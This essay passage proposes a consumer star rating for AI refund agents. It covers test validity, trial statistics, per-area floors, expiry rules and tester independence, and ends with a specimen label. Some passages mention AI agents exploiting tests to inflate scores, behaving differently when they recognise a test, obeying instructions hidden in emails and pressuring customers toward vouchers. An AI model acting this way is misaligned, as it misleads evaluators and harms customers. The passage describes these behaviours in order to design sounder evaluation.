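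A reliability rating needs to count wrongly granted refunds separately from wrongly refused ones. Granting a refund wrongly costs the shop money, while refusing one wrongly saves it money. A shop might therefore be happy with an agent that refuses too often, and the customers who lose out will probably never see the label.

Fairness is harder to measure than the table suggests, because an agent may give different answers to the same request. Suppose the agent decides differently in 10% of cases when the tester changes the customer's name. If it also decides differently in 8% of cases when the tester sends an identical request twice, the name may explain very little. The tester needs both figures, and should also check whether the differences consistently favour one group.

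The star rating should exclude effects on users until someone has a sound way to score them. Until then, the tester could describe any pressure or deception in words. With energy graded separately, five areas remain for the star rating: reliability, misuse, security, privacy and fairness.

According to Schellman, AIUC-1 covers security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and societal impact. CompliancePoint's *What is AIUC-1* lists bias and deception among the harmful outputs that outsiders must test for. But Zeltser advises buyers to look closely at the evidence on safety and societal impact, where documents alone can satisfy some of the requirements.

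In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) make a good argument for assessing both how an organisation builds an AI system and what the system does, because each gives only part of the picture. They tried this approach on a company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and found early evidence that the approach can identify problems specific to a system. They did not try to show that better procedures produce better results.

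Procedures work better as an entry requirement for a star rating than as a source of points. Larch would have to log changes and complaints before it could apply, but good logs would not raise its score. Otherwise, good paperwork could make up for an agent that leaks addresses, much as a well-documented but harmful app could do well on UL's transparency scale.

### Whether the tests measure the right thing

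*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives scheme owners reasons for caution about using published benchmarks to save money. The Oxford-led team reviewed 445 language model benchmarks from papers presented at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the papers defined what they were trying to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. Only 53% of the papers offered evidence of construct validity, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

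The reviewers often judged the same paper differently, and newer or commercial tests may be better. Still, the review found weaknesses in almost every paper, so a scheme owner can't assume a benchmark is good enough just because a leading conference accepted it.

Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics exam that students take without calculators. The exam uses numbers that keep the arithmetic simple, so a good score doesn't predict how well a model handles larger numbers. A refund test could easily have the same fault. Someone inventing requests will tend to write about one item, one date and one polite customer, while a real customer may be angry and want to return half of an order paid for partly with a gift card.

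Tests with the same name may also measure different things. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and compared the rankings. Rankings from benchmarks for the same safety property often agreed only weakly. Those from BBQ-accuracy, a common bias test, were closer to the rankings from reasoning tests than to those from other bias tests. If the scheme owner used BBQ-accuracy to rate fairness, Larch might gain points just by renting a more capable model.

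Two tests of bias can agree weakly without either being a bad test, because they may use different but reasonable definitions. The scheme owner should therefore write down a definition before choosing a test. It could then try two different tests for each area on the first 20 or so products and see whether they rank the products similarly. Records from shops would allow a better check. If staff reverse the decisions of high-scoring agents as often as those of low-scoring ones, the reliability score is not much use.

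Even a well-designed task can give a false score if the agent finds a shortcut. According to OpenAI, METR's test of GPT-5.4 at first suggested that the model could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that some of the successes came from exploiting the test, and excluding those lowered the estimate to about 6 hours. If a program marks Larch's agent as successful whenever a customer leaves satisfied, the agent could do well by refunding everyone. It could also avoid mistakes by handing every difficult case to the shop's staff. People should therefore read a sample of the conversations, and the tester should publish the share of cases that the agent handed to staff. Models may also act differently when they recognise a test.

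Larch could raise its score by training on the test questions, if it could get them. NIST (2026) has started a programme intended to prevent this, the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE). Organisations provide datasets that developers can't see, developers volunteer their models, and NIST tests the models in a closed environment. NIST plans to publish the scores by model name, with measures of uncertainty.

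AITE launched in July with three tests and results from a single model. According to NIST's *FAQs*, its first subjects are quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and users shouldn't assume that a model will do as well on new data. An AITE score would therefore be almost no help in judging how well a model handles refunds. But the scheme owner could copy the method by asking a group of shops for old requests, removing the customers' details and replacing some of the questions every year.

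### How many trials are enough

Some failures should almost never happen in an ordinary conversation, such as paying the wrong person or giving out a stranger's address. Suppose the tester runs 300 ordinary conversations with Larch's agent and sees no failure of this kind. If the true failure rate is p, and the conversations are independent, the chance of that result is

(1 − p)^300

The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

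p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%

An agent that passes all 300 trials in a test could still have a failure rate of about 1%. At that rate, a shop that handles 10,000 requests a month would have around 100 serious failures a month. With 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper limit drops to about 0.1%, or ten failures a month, which may still be too many for privacy.

The calculation depends on the trials being independent, and test writers often produce large numbers of questions by rewording a few. Suppose the 300 conversations consist of 30 situations, each in ten versions. If the agent always handles the ten versions of a situation in the same way, the tester has really run only 30 trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5%. If the versions are only partly alike, the answer is somewhere in between. Statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

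n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here n is the number of trials, m is the number of versions of each situation, and r measures how closely the results for those versions agree, from 0 to 1. If r is 0.5, 300 trials give as much information as about 55 independent ones, and the upper limit is over 5%. The tester can't estimate r from a perfect result, because every version passed, so the estimate has to come from tests of other agents that failed some of the time. Sending one question 300 times is even worse, because it tests only how the agent handles that question.

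Repeated attempts at the whole test make it more likely that an agent will get a failure-free result by luck. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 300 conversations without a failure. If Larch can take the test ten times with fresh questions and publish the best result, its chance of having a failure-free result to publish rises to about 40%. The scheme owner should fix the number of trials in advance and publish every attempt.

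Uncertainty also affects scores for harder tests, where every agent makes mistakes. Suppose each of the five scores is the percentage of 300 deliberately difficult cases an agent handles correctly. If Larch scores 95 for reliability and a competitor scores 92, the difference could easily be due to chance. The uncertainty range for the competitor's score is about 88 to 95.

A cautious rule would award a grade only if the bottom of the range reached the threshold. With a threshold of 90, the competitor's 92 would earn the grade after 1,200 trials, when the bottom of the range is just over 90, but not after 300. This would give vendors a reason to pay for more testing, but large companies can afford more trials than small ones, so the scheme owner might need to subsidise testing for small companies.

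### From five scores to one rating

Suppose Larch gets these results:

| Reliability | Privacy | Fairness | Misuse | Security | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95 | 92 | 90 | 88 | 35 | 80 |

Despite its average of 80, the agent fails if the standard sets a floor of 50 in each area, because it gave in to 65% of the security attacks. A stranger who hides an instruction in an email therefore has a good chance of getting paid. Chance can't explain the failure, since even the top of the range for the agent's security score is only about 41.

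Changing the formula for the average doesn't solve the problem. A geometric mean, which multiplies the five scores and takes the fifth root, penalises a low score more heavily, but it still gives Larch about 75. The scheme owner could give security more weight, but security would have to count for over 73% of the grade to bring the average below 50.

Euro NCAP, the European programme that awards cars up to five stars for safety, provides a precedent. Since 2026, it has scored cars on safe driving, crash avoidance, crash protection and post-crash safety. A car needs a minimum score in all four to earn a given number of stars, so strong crash protection can't make up for weak crash avoidance. Euro NCAP publishes the four scores next to the stars.

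A similar rule for refund agents might look like this:

| Stars | Bottom of the range in every area |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 50 |
| 2 | At least 60 |
| 3 | At least 70 |
| 4 | At least 80 |
| 5 | At least 90 |

If Larch fixed most of the security problem and raised its security score to 76, its average would be about 88. The range for 76 starts at about 71, so the agent would earn three stars. Larch could earn a fourth star only by improving security further, which is probably what its customers need most.

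Floors also have drawbacks. An agent can lose a star by missing a single floor by one point, and with five floors it has five chances to do so through bad luck. The cautious rule makes the floors stricter, since an agent would have to score about 56 across 300 trials to clear a floor of 50. The numbers in the table are also arbitrary. Resisting half of a set of expert attacks may be a decent result, but treating only half of customers consistently is terrible, so a real scheme would need a separate minimum for each area, with a published reason for it.

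### When the rating lapses

AIUC-1 combines a yearly audit with more frequent tests. A certificate lasts 12 months but stays valid only if the agent has technical tests at least every three months, according to *AIUC-1 Certification* by Fin, a company that sells a customer-service agent. Auditors such as Schellman and BSI examine a company's controls (BSI, *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*), and AIUC does the technical testing.

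Quarterly tests are much better than yearly ones, but they still leave gaps. If Larch updates its agent every week, a new fault could go unnoticed for up to three months, and for about six and a half weeks on average. Zeltser advises buyers to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the annual audit. A rating could avoid this problem by printing the date of the most recent test.

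In October 2026, AIUC and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) announced a joint offering that pairs AIUC-1 with SOC 2, an accountant's report on how a service company protects its systems and customers' data. The partners call it the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risks of AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*).

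Pairing SOC 2 with AIUC-1 makes sense for expiry. A SOC 2 auditor can check whether Larch records and approves changes to its software, which the scheme owner needs to know to decide when a new test is due. AIUC-1's tests can then show whether the changed agent still behaves well, which SOC 2 doesn't cover. The SOC 2 criteria may change soon. *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (O'Bannon, 2026) reports that the AICPA is taking comments on a revision until 15 January 2027.

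A rating needs a rule for changes between scheduled tests as well. For Larch, the scheme owner might write:

| Change | Effect on the rating |
|---|---|
| Larch switches to another model or a new version of the same one | Void until a full retest |
| The agent gets a new tool, or its refund limit rises above €100 | Void until a full retest |
| Larch removes or loosens a filter | Void until testers repeat the misuse, security and privacy tests |
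| Larch rewrites the agent's standing instructions | Suspended until a short retest in all five areas |
| Larch fixes a security fault | Stays valid if Larch reports the fix and a short retest follows within 14 days |
| Larch adds a language | Stays valid, but only for the languages already tested |
| A shop changes a setting on the permitted list | No effect |
| Twelve months pass | Lapses |

Without the exception for security fixes, Larch might delay an urgent repair to keep its star rating. But Larch could abuse the exception by calling every update a security fix, so a failed retest should void the rating immediately.

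Larch also doesn't control the model it rents. If the developer replaces the model without telling Larch, Larch can't report the change. The standard should require Larch to rent a fixed version or to get a written promise of advance notice. The scheme owner could also use the agent as an ordinary customer would and check whether its answers still match those in the official test.

A rating can become outdated even if the product stays the same. NIST's outline treats evaluation results as time-bound, particularly for AI, because the conditions in which a system operates can change. For example, fraudsters may discover a new method after an agent is rated. The scheme owner should be able to order an extra security test of every rated agent when that happens.

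Both kinds of change affected Euro NCAP's rating of the Renault Zoe, a small electric car, which fell from five stars in 2013 to none in 2021. The tests had become much harder, and Renault had replaced a side airbag that protected the head and chest with one that protected only the chest. Someone who bought a 2021 Zoe because of its 2013 rating would have been badly misled.

### A specimen label

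The label also has to help buyers judge the tester. AIUC writes its standard, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that certification makes available. Zeltser considers this combination of roles the most important concern about AIUC-1. AIUC's founders reply that insurance gives them a reason to be strict, because they would lose money if certified agents caused claims.

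Their argument is somewhat persuasive for losses that AIUC insures, such as a wave of fraudulent refunds. It is weaker for harms that rarely lead to a claim. A customer who wrongly loses €20 is unlikely to sue, so AIUC would probably never pay for that mistake. The vendor also chooses its own auditor under AIUC-1, and auditors compete for repeat business, as credit rating agencies did.

Schellman's chief executive, Desai, argues that executives who buy AI need to know who did an assessment, whether they had the right expertise, which safeguards they examined and what they left out. A label for the improved version of Larch's agent could include all of this:

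| Larch refund agent, version 4.3 | ★★★ |
|---|---|
| **Weakest area** | Security |
| **Scores out of 100, with ranges** | Reliability 95 (92–97); privacy 92 (88–95); fairness 90 (86–93); misuse 88 (84–91); security 76 (71–80) |
| **Serious failures in ordinary use** | None in 3,000 conversations; the true rate could be up to 0.1% |
| **Cases passed to staff** | 14% |
| **Effects on users** | In some conversations, the agent asked customers three times to accept a voucher instead of a refund |
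| **Energy grade** | B (0.6 Wh per correctly handled request) |
| **What the rating covers** | Standard installation, English and French, refunds up to €100, all safeguards on |
| **Dates** | Tested 9–27 November 2026; next test due by 27 February 2027; lapses on 27 November 2027 or after a listed change |
| **Earlier results** | Version 4.2 failed on security |
| **Tester** | Alder Laboratory, with accreditation for this test method |
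| **Who chose and paid the tester** | The scheme owner chose it and paid it from a pool of fees from all vendors |
| **Tester's other business with Larch** | None in the past three years |
| **What the tester could not examine** | The rented model's training data and internal workings |
| **Who checked the tester** | A second laboratory repeated 10% of the trials and found no significant difference |

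Few shoppers will read 14 rows, so the front of the label could show only the stars, the weakest area, the energy grade and the expiry date, with a link to the rest. Like an AI Assurance Level, the entry on what the tester could not examine helps readers judge how far to trust the scores.

The facts about the tester should come from the scheme owner's records, since neither Larch nor Alder has much reason to disclose a conflict of interest. If Alder had helped Larch design its filters, the label would have to say so, and the scheme owner should have chosen another laboratory. The scheme owner should also disclose its own funding on the label.
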